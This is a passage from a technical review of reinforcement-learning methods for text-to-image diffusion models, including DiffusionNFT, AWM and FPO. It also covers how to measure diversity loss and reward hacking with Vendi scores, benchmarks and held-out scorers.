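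Training on finished images removes the need to choose a noise scale or compute step probabilities that depend on it. The program stores images instead of whole sampling paths. Training and testing can both use the ODE sampler. The reward model then scores clean images, and sampling differs between training and testing only in the number of steps.

Removing the stochastic sampler and step probabilities doesn't fix the flaws in the reward. Training still pushes the model toward the highest-scoring images, and repeated rounds compound this effect. Credit assignment doesn't improve either, because every timestep is still trained on a single score for the whole image.

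Reward-weighted regression cannot push the model away from poor images because its weights are never negative. It can only give those images less weight.

### How DiffusionNFT uses poor images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, add that push. They first turn each reward into a number between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½·clip((R − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all the rewards. An image that scores half of Z above its group's mean gets r = 0.75, so it counts as 75% a positive example and 25% a negative one. An image that scores more than Z above the mean gets r = 1, which limits the influence of a single badly overrated image.

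Training separate networks on the positive and negative examples would be expensive. DiffusionNFT instead builds both predictions from the network in training, v_θ, and the one that generated the images, v_old:

v⁺ = (1 − b)·v_old + b·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b)·v_old − b·v_θ

The paper writes b as β, but it is not a KL weight. With b = 1, v⁺ is simply v_θ, and v⁻ is its mirror image on the other side of v_old. Writing v for the image's own velocity, x_1 − x_0, the loss is

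r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

A poor image pulls v⁻ toward its own velocity v, which pushes v_θ the opposite way. Suppose that for one pixel v_old is −1.2 and v is −1.0. With b = 1, the loss for this image alone is lowest at v_θ = −1.1 if r = 0.75, and at −1.3 if r = 0.25. With b = 0.1, the minimum for r = 0.75 moves to −0.2, far beyond v, so a small b means a stronger update.

Expanding the squares shows what the loss contains. Apart from a constant, it equals

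b²·‖v_θ − v_old‖² − 2b·(2r − 1)·(v − v_old)·(v_θ − v_old)

The first term penalizes distance from the model that generated the images, which restrains each DiffusionNFT update. The second term rewards movement toward good images and away from bad ones, with 2r − 1 acting as a clipped advantage. The loss does not penalize distance from the original model, so small changes can add up over many updates, as they do with clipping.

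Zheng and colleagues prove that the best solution moves v_old in a direction that raises the average reward. This direction is the covariance between r and v among the images that could have led to x_t. For small updates, the result is the old distribution multiplied by exp(advantage/b), where the advantage uses Z as its scale. At b = 1, an unclipped GRPO update has the same target, so this result gives no reason to expect more diversity from DiffusionNFT.

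Larger updates can overshoot. Suppose a pixel is either −1, with r = 0, or +1, with r = 1, and a noisy image makes +1 75% likely. The old model's expected clean value is 0.5. With b = 1, DiffusionNFT's target is 1.25, and it falls toward 1 as the noisy value rises and +1 becomes certain. No real distribution behaves this way, because the expected clean value cannot fall as the noisy value rises. DiffusionNFT's target extrapolates, much as classifier-free guidance does, so the model can lose consistency with a valid forward process. Zheng and colleagues say that training on blended images preserves this consistency, which is true of reward-weighted regression but not always of DiffusionNFT. *Reward Score Matching* likewise treats DiffusionNFT as a closely related method that does not reduce exactly to the paper's common form.

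### The slowly updated sampling model

After each iteration, DiffusionNFT moves the sampling model part of the way toward the trained one:

θ_old becomes η·θ_old + (1 − η)·θ

When η = 0, the newest model generates the next images. Rewards rise quickly at first, but training becomes unstable and can collapse. At η = 0.9, the sampling model is on average nine updates behind, and training is slow. Zheng and colleagues start near zero and raise η by 0.001 per iteration, usually to a maximum of 0.5. For text rendering, which was less stable, they raised the maximum to 0.999. If η rose at the same rate, the higher maximum would have no effect before iteration 500. The text model they evaluated had trained for only 150 iterations, so something else may have stabilized it.

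Their other ablations show how much the method depends on its details:

- Without the negative part of the loss, rewards collapsed almost immediately.
- Generating the training images with an ODE sampler worked better than with an SDE sampler, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.
- Giving more weight to timesteps near pure noise made training more stable, while a weight of 1 − t made it collapse.

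The first result is surprising because training on good examples alone is a strong baseline for language models. One possible explanation is that a positive-only loss also teaches the model to imitate its own sampling errors, which good and bad images share. When the loss includes the negative part, the advantages average to about zero, so the effect of these shared errors mostly cancels.

Zheng and colleagues' final weighting, t divided by the average error in the predicted velocity, favors noisy timesteps. This could matter for diversity, because these are the early steps that determine layout. Flow-GRPO's gradient emphasizes late steps instead.

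*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

### DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO at similar rewards

Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using the same group size of 24 and the same learning rate. DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster in elapsed time across four rewards. In its most prominent result, it raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations. The starting score is low because classifier-free guidance was turned off. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before this training.

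The following results are for models trained on one reward at a time, all starting without guidance.

| Training reward and method | Iterations | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | CLIP score | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with guidance | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 0.85 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 | 0.277 | 0.248 | 0.74 |
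| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.271 | 0.251 | 0.68 |
| Text rendering, Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 21.94 | 0.280 | 0.257 | 0.31 |
| Text rendering, DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 21.63 | 0.281 | 0.246 | 0.37 |
| PickScore, Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 23.62 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 1.17 |
| PickScore, DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24.03 | 0.270 | 0.315 | 1.29 |

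On the two rule-based rewards, both methods finish with nearly the same training score, so their other scores can be compared fairly. DiffusionNFT is slightly better on some and slightly worse on others. After GenEval training, both models score below the untrained model with guidance on every other measure. DiffusionNFT takes a quarter as many iterations to reach this point, but its other scores fall by about as much.

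The text-trained models had lost enough general quality that Zheng and colleagues turned guidance back on to measure their other scores. Even with guidance, ImageReward was less than half its original value for both methods. With PickScore as the training reward, DiffusionNFT reached the higher reward and scored higher on most other measures, although both models got worse at GenEval.

Zheng and colleagues also tested Flow-GRPO's released GenEval model, which scores 0.95 on GenEval, 0.66 on text, 22.51 on PickScore and 1.06 on ImageReward. All but the GenEval score are well above those of the single-reward DiffusionNFT model. The ImageReward score is close to the 1.03 that the Flow-GRPO paper reports for training with the KL term, and far from the 0.44 it reports without it. Keeping the model close to the original may therefore protect quality more than the choice between these two families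 of methods does, though the released model also uses guidance.

Zheng and colleagues trained their main model on five rewards, starting with preference and prompt match and then adding GenEval and text rendering. Without guidance, it reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text rendering and 23.80 on PickScore. Three scores outside the training rewards also rose, including ImageReward, which went from 0.85 for the original model with guidance to 1.49. This suggests that broader rewards prevent much of the damage seen in the single-reward runs. But the Flow-GRPO models used for comparison were each trained on one reward, so the results do not show that DiffusionNFT handles several rewards better, and none of these scores measures diversity.

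### Advantage Weighted Matching

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents a second forward-process method, based on a criticism of how GRPO learns. It shows that raising the probability of a denoising step is a form of score matching, the training objective behind diffusion models. In ordinary training, the network learns which way a noisy image x_t should move from a comparison with the clean image x_0, whereas a policy gradient compares x_t with x_s, the slightly less noisy image that the sampler produced next.

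Both comparisons give the right direction on average, but x_s contains noise of its own. In each coordinate, this adds variance of

κ = (1 − t)²s² / (t²·[t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²])

For a step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.4, κ is 3.2. By comparison, the variance with a clean target would be 2 if the pixels of clean images followed a standard Gaussian distribution. A smaller step, to s = 0.48, raises κ to 23. Shorter steps therefore make each comparison much noisier, although a path with shorter steps also gives more comparisons to average.

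Xue, Ge and colleagues checked the effect in ordinary training on two small-image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64. With the same network, settings and amount of training, noisy targets led to worse images. This supports the variance argument but doesn't test reinforcement learning, where the reward also adds noise.

A further proof extends the theory to rewards by showing that, for the first update on a batch, the expected policy gradient is proportional to an advantage-weighted gradient with clean targets. It assumes the memoryless schedule from the previous section, whose sampler exactly reverses the forward process. Neither Flow-GRPO nor DanceGRPO uses that schedule, so the equivalence is not exact for either.

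Their method, AWM, applies the conclusion directly. Its loss for each image is

A·‖v − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + β·w(t)·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

where A is the advantage and w(t) weights the timesteps. (The first term can carry a timestep weight too.) A positive advantage pulls the prediction toward the image's velocity and a negative one pushes it away. Without the second term, a negative advantage would reward moving away without limit. The first update is almost the same as DiffusionNFT's, because the gradient of DiffusionNFT's loss also reduces to an advantage times the ordinary flow-matching gradient when v_θ = v_old.

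In the experiments, v_ref comes from a moving average of the model being trained, not from the original model. The penalty therefore smooths the updates but does not keep the model near its starting point. This may be why AWM trained well on images generated by its newest version, while DiffusionNFT became unstable. Also using a moving average to generate the images gave a slightly lower final GenEval score.

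AWM also shows that a method can avoid step probabilities and still use a stochastic sampler. Its main runs generate images with a 14-step stochastic sampler, then estimate the loss for each image from six noisy versions of it. In a separate comparison, ODE and SDE sampling gave similar results on text rendering and ImageReward. Zheng and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for ODE sampling, perhaps because their SDE sampler left more noise in the images.

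The table compares GPU hours at roughly equal training scores.

| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO: score, GPU hours | AWM: score, GPU hours | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text | 0.89, 415.9 | 0.92, 21.8 | 19.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.01, 956.1 | 23.11, 27.6 | 34.7 |
| FLUX, text | 0.95, 343.6 | 0.95, 40.3 | 8.5 |
| FLUX, PickScore | 23.08, 339.2 | 23.08, 49.8 | 6.8 |

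On GenEval, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 with 16.5 times less compute and eventually reached 0.985. Its early gains came much faster than its later ones. Raising PickScore to 24.03 on Stable Diffusion took 992 GPU hours, slightly more than the whole Flow-GRPO run.

The variance argument probably explains only part of the speedup. AWM trains without guidance, which saves one of the two network evaluations that Stable Diffusion otherwise needs at each step. FLUX.1-dev has guidance built in and needs only one, which may help to explain its smaller speedups. An earlier configuration of AWM was 10.5 times faster than Flow-GRPO on PickScore, rather than 34.7 times, so the speedup also depends on settings. If the Flow-GRPO baselines used the KL term, which ties the model to the original and slows training, dropping it would also account for some of the difference.

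Xue, Ge and colleagues conclude that AWM does not reduce generation quality. But their main comparisons use the training rewards and sample images generated after 100 updates, so they provide little evidence about reward hacking or diversity.

### Replacing the likelihood ratio with a difference of losses

DiffusionNFT abandons the importance ratio. Flow Policy Optimization (FPO) keeps it but estimates it in another way. As Nahim and colleagues observe, much of the research on reinforcement learning for flow models consists of finding workable updates when exact likelihoods are hard to calculate. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025), which introduced FPO, uses

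ratio = exp(L_old − L_θ)

where L is the flow-matching loss on one generated sample. If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the ratio is e^0.05, or about 1.05, which means that the sample has become more likely. PPO's clipping and GRPO's advantages then work as before. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping begins when the loss has fallen by 0.18 or risen by 0.22.

FPO estimates the losses by drawing several pairs of timestep and noise for each sample, mixing the noise into the sample according to the timestep, and averaging the squared errors (*Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, 2026). It uses the same pairs for the old and new models, so much of the random error cancels when it subtracts one loss from the other.

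*ReFPO* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a suitably weighted flow-matching loss equals, up to a constant, the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, but the gap between them can change during training, so the difference in losses only approximates the change in log-likelihood. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), which trains robot controllers, accordingly calls the ratio a surrogate for policy change.

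For images, a closer approximation to likelihood may not be desirable, because likelihood depends heavily on fine detail and people care at least as much about layout. The ELBO uses a weight of (1 − t)/t, so an error at t = 0.1 counts 81 times as much as one at t = 0.9. Xue, Ge and colleagues use the same kind of ratio in AWM but found that weights of 1 or t worked better.

As in ordinary clipping, the ratio in FPO can also depend heavily on the number of coordinates. If the average loss over the 65,536 coordinates of a compressed image falls by 0.001, the ratio is 1.001 when the code averages the loss and more than 10^28 when it sums the loss. A clip range that works for a robot's few joints could therefore be meaningless for an image.

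For the first update on a batch, FPO's gradient is the advantage times the flow-matching gradient, as in AWM. The two methods differ when the model trains on the same batch more than once, because FPO's clipping then takes effect. This clipping does not keep the model close to the original model. *ReFPO* and the two robot papers apply the ratio to actions rather than images, so they provide little evidence about diversity across image seeds.

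### Keeping the ODE sampler and perturbing the starting noise

Another approach, which includes Neighbor GRPO, keeps the deterministic sampler and creates a group by slightly changing one starting noise. For example, replacing x_1 with

√(1 − h²)·x_1 + h·z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise, keeps the start a valid Gaussian sample. With h = 0.3, two such neighbours have a correlation of 0.91. Their images will usually be similar, and any difference in score comes from the change in starting noise.

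Training cannot make the better starting noise more common, so it has to change where the velocity field carries samples, for example by pulling each path toward its higher-scoring neighbours and away from its lower-scoring ones.

A finite-difference estimate uses two scores to calculate how the reward changes along a direction. If moving a noisy image 0.1 along some direction gives a final score of 0.82 and moving it 0.1 the opposite way gives 0.80, the estimated slope along that direction is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. Flow-GRPO already estimates the same kind of slope from random noise. A finite difference needs no derivative from the scorer, but small changes to the image often leave an object count unchanged, which makes the estimated slope zero.

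Local comparisons could preserve some variety, because a starting noise that leads to a red car is compared mainly with others that lead to red cars. They could also make neighbouring starting noises converge on the same image. Changing the starting noise does not keep the model close to the original, and the usual KL term cannot do so either, because it becomes infinite for a deterministic step. A penalty on the squared difference in velocity, as in AWM, would still work.

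### Choosing a method

Forward-process training is a good first choice when compute is the main constraint, especially if the reward is sensitive to noise in the images. DiffusionNFT and AWM both report large compute savings. These results come from the methods' own developers and depend on the settings, but small differences in tuning can't explain savings this large. AWM is the simpler of the two because it makes one update per batch. DiffusionNFT suits a system that generates images with an older copy of the model, because it needs no importance ratio. An FPO ratio is worth considering when generating images takes a lot of compute and the model must train on each batch several times.

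GRPO with a stochastic sampler is still useful for controlling particular steps. Branching can show which step improved an image, and training on a narrow window of steps can limit it to layout or detail. A forward-process method can reweight timesteps, but it cannot identify which part of the sampling path led to the reward.

A faster method may reach the same collapsed state sooner, with less time to notice it, so the speed results are no reason to expect more varied images. DiffusionNFT's text reward approached 1 within about 100 iterations, so saving a checkpoint every few hundred iterations would miss the whole rise. It makes sense to use some of the saved compute for frequent checkpoints and for testing several penalty strengths.

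The most relevant evidence on diversity is the experiment at the end of the previous section, where the improvement came from an explicit diversity term and not from forward-process training itself.

AWM's penalty can also easily keep the model close to the original, by taking v_ref from the original model instead of a moving average. If w(t) = t, the penalty weights a change in velocity at t = 0.9 nine times as heavily as one at t = 0.1, whereas Flow-GRPO's KL term gives more weight to low t. AWM's penalty would therefore protect layout more than texture, so training on a preference model might still need a second reward that penalizes an overprocessed look.

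## Measuring diversity and reward hacking

Saving checkpoints often is useful only if the tests run on them can detect both reward hacking and loss of diversity.

### Pairwise distance and the Vendi score

The simplest measure of diversity is the mean pairwise distance. A fixed vision network φ turns each of n images for one prompt into a vector, and the measure averages the distance d over all pairs:

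D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(φ(x_i), φ(x_j))

Some papers use Euclidean distance and others use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The two have different scales, so for vectors of length 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.70 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.245.

Which differences between images count as diversity depends on the network used to compare them. DINO was trained on images alone and responds mainly to objects and their arrangement. CLIP was trained to match images with text, so it tends to place images that fit the same prompt close together. LPIPS compares a network's responses at matching positions in two images, so moving the subject sideways raises the distance even if nothing else changes. DreamSim follows human judgements of similarity more closely.

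The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, estimates how many distinct images a set contains. Let K be the n × n matrix of cosine similarities between the images, with 1 on the diagonal, and let λ_1, …, λ_n be the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1. Then

Vendi = exp(−Σ_i λ_i·log λ_i)

The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of zero.

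Suppose four images form two identical pairs, and images from different pairs have a similarity of 0. In K/4, each pair forms a 2 × 2 block with every entry equal to 1/4, and all other entries are zero. Each block has eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0, so the four eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The Vendi score is exp(2 × 0.5 × log 2) = 2, which matches the number of distinct images.

The mean cosine distance in this example is 0.67, because two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1. Four different images with a similarity of 1/3 between every pair have the same mean distance, but their Vendi score is 3.46. Mean distance therefore can't distinguish two images that each appear twice from four moderately different ones.

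Different images for one prompt usually have some similarity. If the two pairs above had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the Vendi score would be only 1.22. Similarity depends on the network used to measure it, so Vendi scores from different networks are not comparable. For the same images from untrained FLUX, Tan and colleagues report an average Vendi score of 5.14 with DINO features and 1.15 with PickScore features.

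### How diversity scores can mislead

Noise and artifacts can inflate diversity scores. Suppose a model draws the same picture 100 times, but random flaws reduce the similarity between any two copies to 0.8. The Vendi score is 4.1, slightly higher than for four completely different pictures repeated 25 times each. Mean cosine distance ranks these two sets correctly (0.20 against 0.76), so both measures are worth calculating. The Vendi score also depends on the number of images. With eight flawed copies instead of 100, it would be 2.2.

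Measured diversity also depends on which network supplies the features. When Tan and colleagues trained FLUX with the strongest version of their Perc-VC penalty, using PickScore's encoder, the Vendi score rose from 2.61 to 7.33 in CLIP features but only from 5.14 to 5.44 in DINO features. PickScore's encoder is closely related to CLIP's, so some of the increase in CLIP features probably isn't variety that a viewer would notice.

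Pooling images from different prompts can hide sameness within each prompt. A model that always draws the same dog, the same bridge and the same cake has no variety within any of those three prompts, but a pooled sample still contains three very different pictures. Researchers should calculate diversity separately for each prompt and then average the results.

The average Vendi score doesn't show how much diversity varies between prompts. For example, the average is 5 whether every prompt scores 5 or half score 9 and half score 1. Tan and colleagues therefore also plot scores for 50 individual prompts.

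### Benchmarks for preference-trained models

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for models that converge on whatever a preference model favours. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for faces, artistic style, layout and photographic tone. Each prompt explicitly requests a particular attribute, such as a style of painting or a black-and-white photograph. Automatic measures estimate how widely the images vary.

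The following results are for FLUX.1-dev. A lower face score means more varied faces, while higher scores mean more variety in the other three columns.

| Model and training reward | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Faces | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained FLUX | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
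| Flow-GRPO, HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO, HPS and CLIP score | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPS and CLIP score | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| D²-Align, HPS | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Training on HPS alone reduced variety on all four measures with both GRPO methods. Adding CLIP score as a second reward restored the variety of faces but not of styles, so a single diversity score could have missed the remaining loss. The runs with two rewards also gained less on HPS, which may explain part of their advantage in variety.

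DivGenBench tests whether a model follows prompts that ask for different things, not how much its images vary across seeds. A model that follows each prompt could do well even if it returned the same picture for every seed of a given prompt. If a model produces a glossy colour picture when the prompt asks for black and white, the fault is visible in one image. The benchmark therefore detects reward hacking at least as much as loss of diversity. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the collapse as a form of reward hacking.

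D²-Align builds on the observation that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowers the HPS score of a glossy picture. The method learns a vector that corrects HPS's encoding of the prompt, then trains the generator by differentiating the corrected score. D²-Align has the same HPS and GenEval scores as Flow-GRPO trained on two rewards, and its images are more varied on all four measures. D²-Align also replaces GRPO, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction, but the method performed worse without the learned vector.

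Another benchmark, DiverseHumans, tests whether people within one picture look different. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, DisCo, a method that penalizes similar faces, raised the share of unique faces from below 50% to 98.6%. This measure would not detect a model that drew the same varied crowd for every seed.

### Human judgements of diversity

People can judge diversity well if they know which kind to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, using ten concept-attribute pairs. Some sets of images kept the concept fixed and varied the attribute, such as chairs made of different materials, while others did the reverse. Raters compared two sets and chose the more diverse one or called them equal.

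With four images per set and no attribute named, the raters gave the intended answer 30.0% of the time, which is about chance. Naming the attribute raised this to 82.5%. With eight images per set and the attribute named, accuracy was 53.3%, but it rose to 77.9% when raters first counted the different values they saw.

The full benchmark has 86 such pairs, including the colour of an apple and the species of a tree. Albuquerque and colleagues generated 20 images per prompt with each of five models, and raters compared sets of eight images. The Vendi score matched the raters' choice of the more diverse set in roughly 65% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When the raters' counts differed by more than four, the match rate rose to about 80%.

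The Vendi score is therefore better at detecting a severe collapse than a small difference between two methods. Averaging over many prompts also helps. When Albuquerque and colleagues used Vendi scores to rank the five models, none of the rankings reversed a significant human result. However, features from Inception, an older image classifier, worked poorly when the background changed but the animal stayed the same. The same problem could arise with a portrait model that puts the same face in front of different backgrounds.

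Volunteers in Tan and colleagues' user study judged diversity in general, so their answers don't show which aspects of the images were more varied. Useful attributes to specify when measuring diversity in GRPO-trained models would include face, pose, camera angle and colour palette.

### How to test for reward hacking

A held-out metric is the easiest test to run, so it can be used on every checkpoint. A "gold" scorer is more reliable but may be too slow or take too much compute to use in training. GRPO-Guard approximated one by averaging the scores of three existing models. An unrelated benchmark tests an ability that the reward doesn't measure, such as counting objects after training on a preference score. Human raters are slower, but they can notice flaws that nobody anticipated.

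A held-out metric fails to detect reward hacking when it shares too much of the proxy's bias. Suppose a glossy finish lowers an image's true quality by 1 point, but the proxy's bias adds 3 points, so the proxy score rises by 2. If a held-out metric has a fraction c of that bias, its score changes by 3c − 1 points, which is an increase whenever c is above 1/3. With half the proxy's bias, the held-out score would rise by 0.5 points although true quality fell.

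Scorers often share a bias because they use the same encoder. Hong and colleagues note that HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and that Aesthetic Score is a small network on top of CLIP features. None of these three is a strong check on another. ImageReward uses a different encoder, BLIP, while DeQA and UnifiedReward use vision-language models. Scorers with different encoders can still share a bias if they were trained on the same people's choices.

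Evaluating with a different encoder isn't always enough to detect reward hacking. When Chen and colleagues trained FLUX with Flow-GRPO on HPS, ImageReward rose from 1.670 to 1.703, and Q-Align, a quality score from a vision-language model, rose from 4.922 to 4.969. But the images matched their prompts less well: GenEval fell by 22% and CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.283. ImageReward and Q-Align use different architectures, but neither registered this decline. At least one check should therefore measure an ability that the reward doesn't measure.

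A steady DeQA score doesn't rule out artifacts such as duplicated limbs or distorted objects, even though DeQA did reveal the loss of image quality in Flow-GRPO's GenEval run without a KL term. When Hong and colleagues tested DeQA on 202 image pairs, it gave the artifact-free picture the higher score in only 104, an accuracy of 0.51. MANIQA, another image-quality score, had an accuracy of 0.39.

### How the main studies measured diversity

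The Flow-GRPO paper claims that rewards rose with little loss of quality or diversity. Its evidence is sample images and four scores for quality and preference, none of which compares images with each other. Later studies measure diversity directly, but in different ways.

| Experiment | Images compared | Diversity measure | Matched on reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Sample images | None | Roughly, with and without the KL term |
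| Perceptual entropy on FLUX | 100 for each of 85 prompts | Distance in DINO and CLIP; Vendi score in those and two reward models' features | No |
| DiverseGRPO | Images for the same prompt | DreamSim distance | Nearly |
| GARDO | Images from each trained model | Cosine distance | Yes against GRPO without a penalty; no against the KL run |
| BranchGRPO | 4,096 from each method | Distance between the two collections | No |
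| DivGenBench | Images for 3,200 prompts | Variety of faces, styles, layouts and tones | No |

DiverseGRPO comes close to a fair comparison, but its main results table omits the DreamSim distance for the untrained models, so it does not show how much of the original variety either method preserved.

The size of an improvement depends heavily on the measure. In a comparison of two models trained from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that DiverseGRPO improved on Flow-GRPO by 19% in DreamSim distance and 184% in BeyondFID, a score that compares the trained model's images with the original model's. A percentage gain in one paper therefore can't be compared with a gain on a different measure in another.

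Sampling settings also affect the results. DiverseGRPO's evaluation used 40 steps and a guidance scale of 4.5 on Stable Diffusion, and 28 steps and a scale of 3.5 on FLUX. DanceGRPO's evaluation used the ODE sampler, Chunk-GRPO's used the original model for the last 20 of 50 steps, and DiffusionNFT's main results used no guidance. Stronger guidance generally makes images for the same prompt more alike, so the effect of changing this setting could be mistaken for an effect of training.

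Tan and colleagues measured quality on prompts from the test set of a human preference dataset, but measured diversity on PartiPrompts, a general collection of prompts. The combined results would therefore not show whether a model lost diversity on one kind of prompt and gained quality on another.

Diversity is easier to compare between runs that reach the same reward. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, the DRIFT method was 9% to 43% more diverse than its competitors at equal alignment with the reward, and 60% to 66% better aligned at equal diversity. *Reward Score Matching* compares methods by their trade-off between reward and distance from the original distribution, though that distance only partly reflects diversity.

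### A procedure for judging a run

The following procedure tests for both failures and can be used with any of the training methods:

1. Choose 50 to 100 prompts that are not in the training data. Include some that leave an obvious attribute open, such as "an apple", and others that ask for an unusual style, an exact number of objects or written text.
2. Fix the starting noises, sampler, number of steps and guidance scale, and use them for every checkpoint. Generate the same number of images for each prompt, for example 20.
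3. Generate two batches from the base model with different starting noises. The difference between their scores shows how much variation to expect by chance.
4. Save checkpoints throughout the rise in reward.
5. At each checkpoint, measure the training reward, a held-out scorer from a different family and a benchmark for an ability the reward ignores. For each prompt, also calculate the mean distance and the Vendi score with two networks that played no part in training.
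6. Plot diversity against reward, with one point for each checkpoint and one curve for each run. Compare runs at the same reward.
7. Arrange the images in a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each seed. Compare it with the base model's grid, with the labels hidden if possible.

With 85 prompts, 20 images per prompt and 40 sampling steps, sampling from each checkpoint takes 68,000 network evaluations, excluding any extra ones for guidance. Flow-GRPO uses about as many to sample 280 training groups. Generating 100 images per prompt, as Tan and colleagues did, would take five times as much computation.

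A small difference in the average may come from a few prompts. Albuquerque and colleagues count how many concepts each model wins and apply a binomial test, which can also be used to compare two checkpoints. With 86 prompts and no ties, one checkpoint would need to be more diverse on at least 53 for the difference to be significant at the 95% level.

These patterns suggest what has happened during training:

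| Training reward | Held-out checks | Diversity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady or rising | Steady | Real improvement |
| Rises | Steady or rising | Falls | Loss of diversity without reward hacking |
| Rises | Fall | Steady | Reward hacking through a flaw that varied images share, such as an oily finish |
| Rises | Fall | Falls | Both failures |
| Rises | Fall | Rises | Reward hacking, with noise or artifacts possibly inflating the diversity score |
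| Level, near its maximum | Fall | Steady or falling | Training continued too long after the reward stopped improving |
| Falls | Fall | Any | A breakdown in training |

The grid of images is most useful when the scores conflict. If the Vendi score falls with DINO features but not with CLIP features, for example, the grid may show that the layouts have converged while colours and styles still vary.

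A fall in diversity can be desirable. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the base model draws anywhere from two to six, training should remove that variation. Recalculating the diversity scores using only images that match the prompt, with equal numbers from each model, helps separate mistakes from useful variety. If the difference between the base and trained models mostly disappears, the base model's extra variety came largely from its errors.
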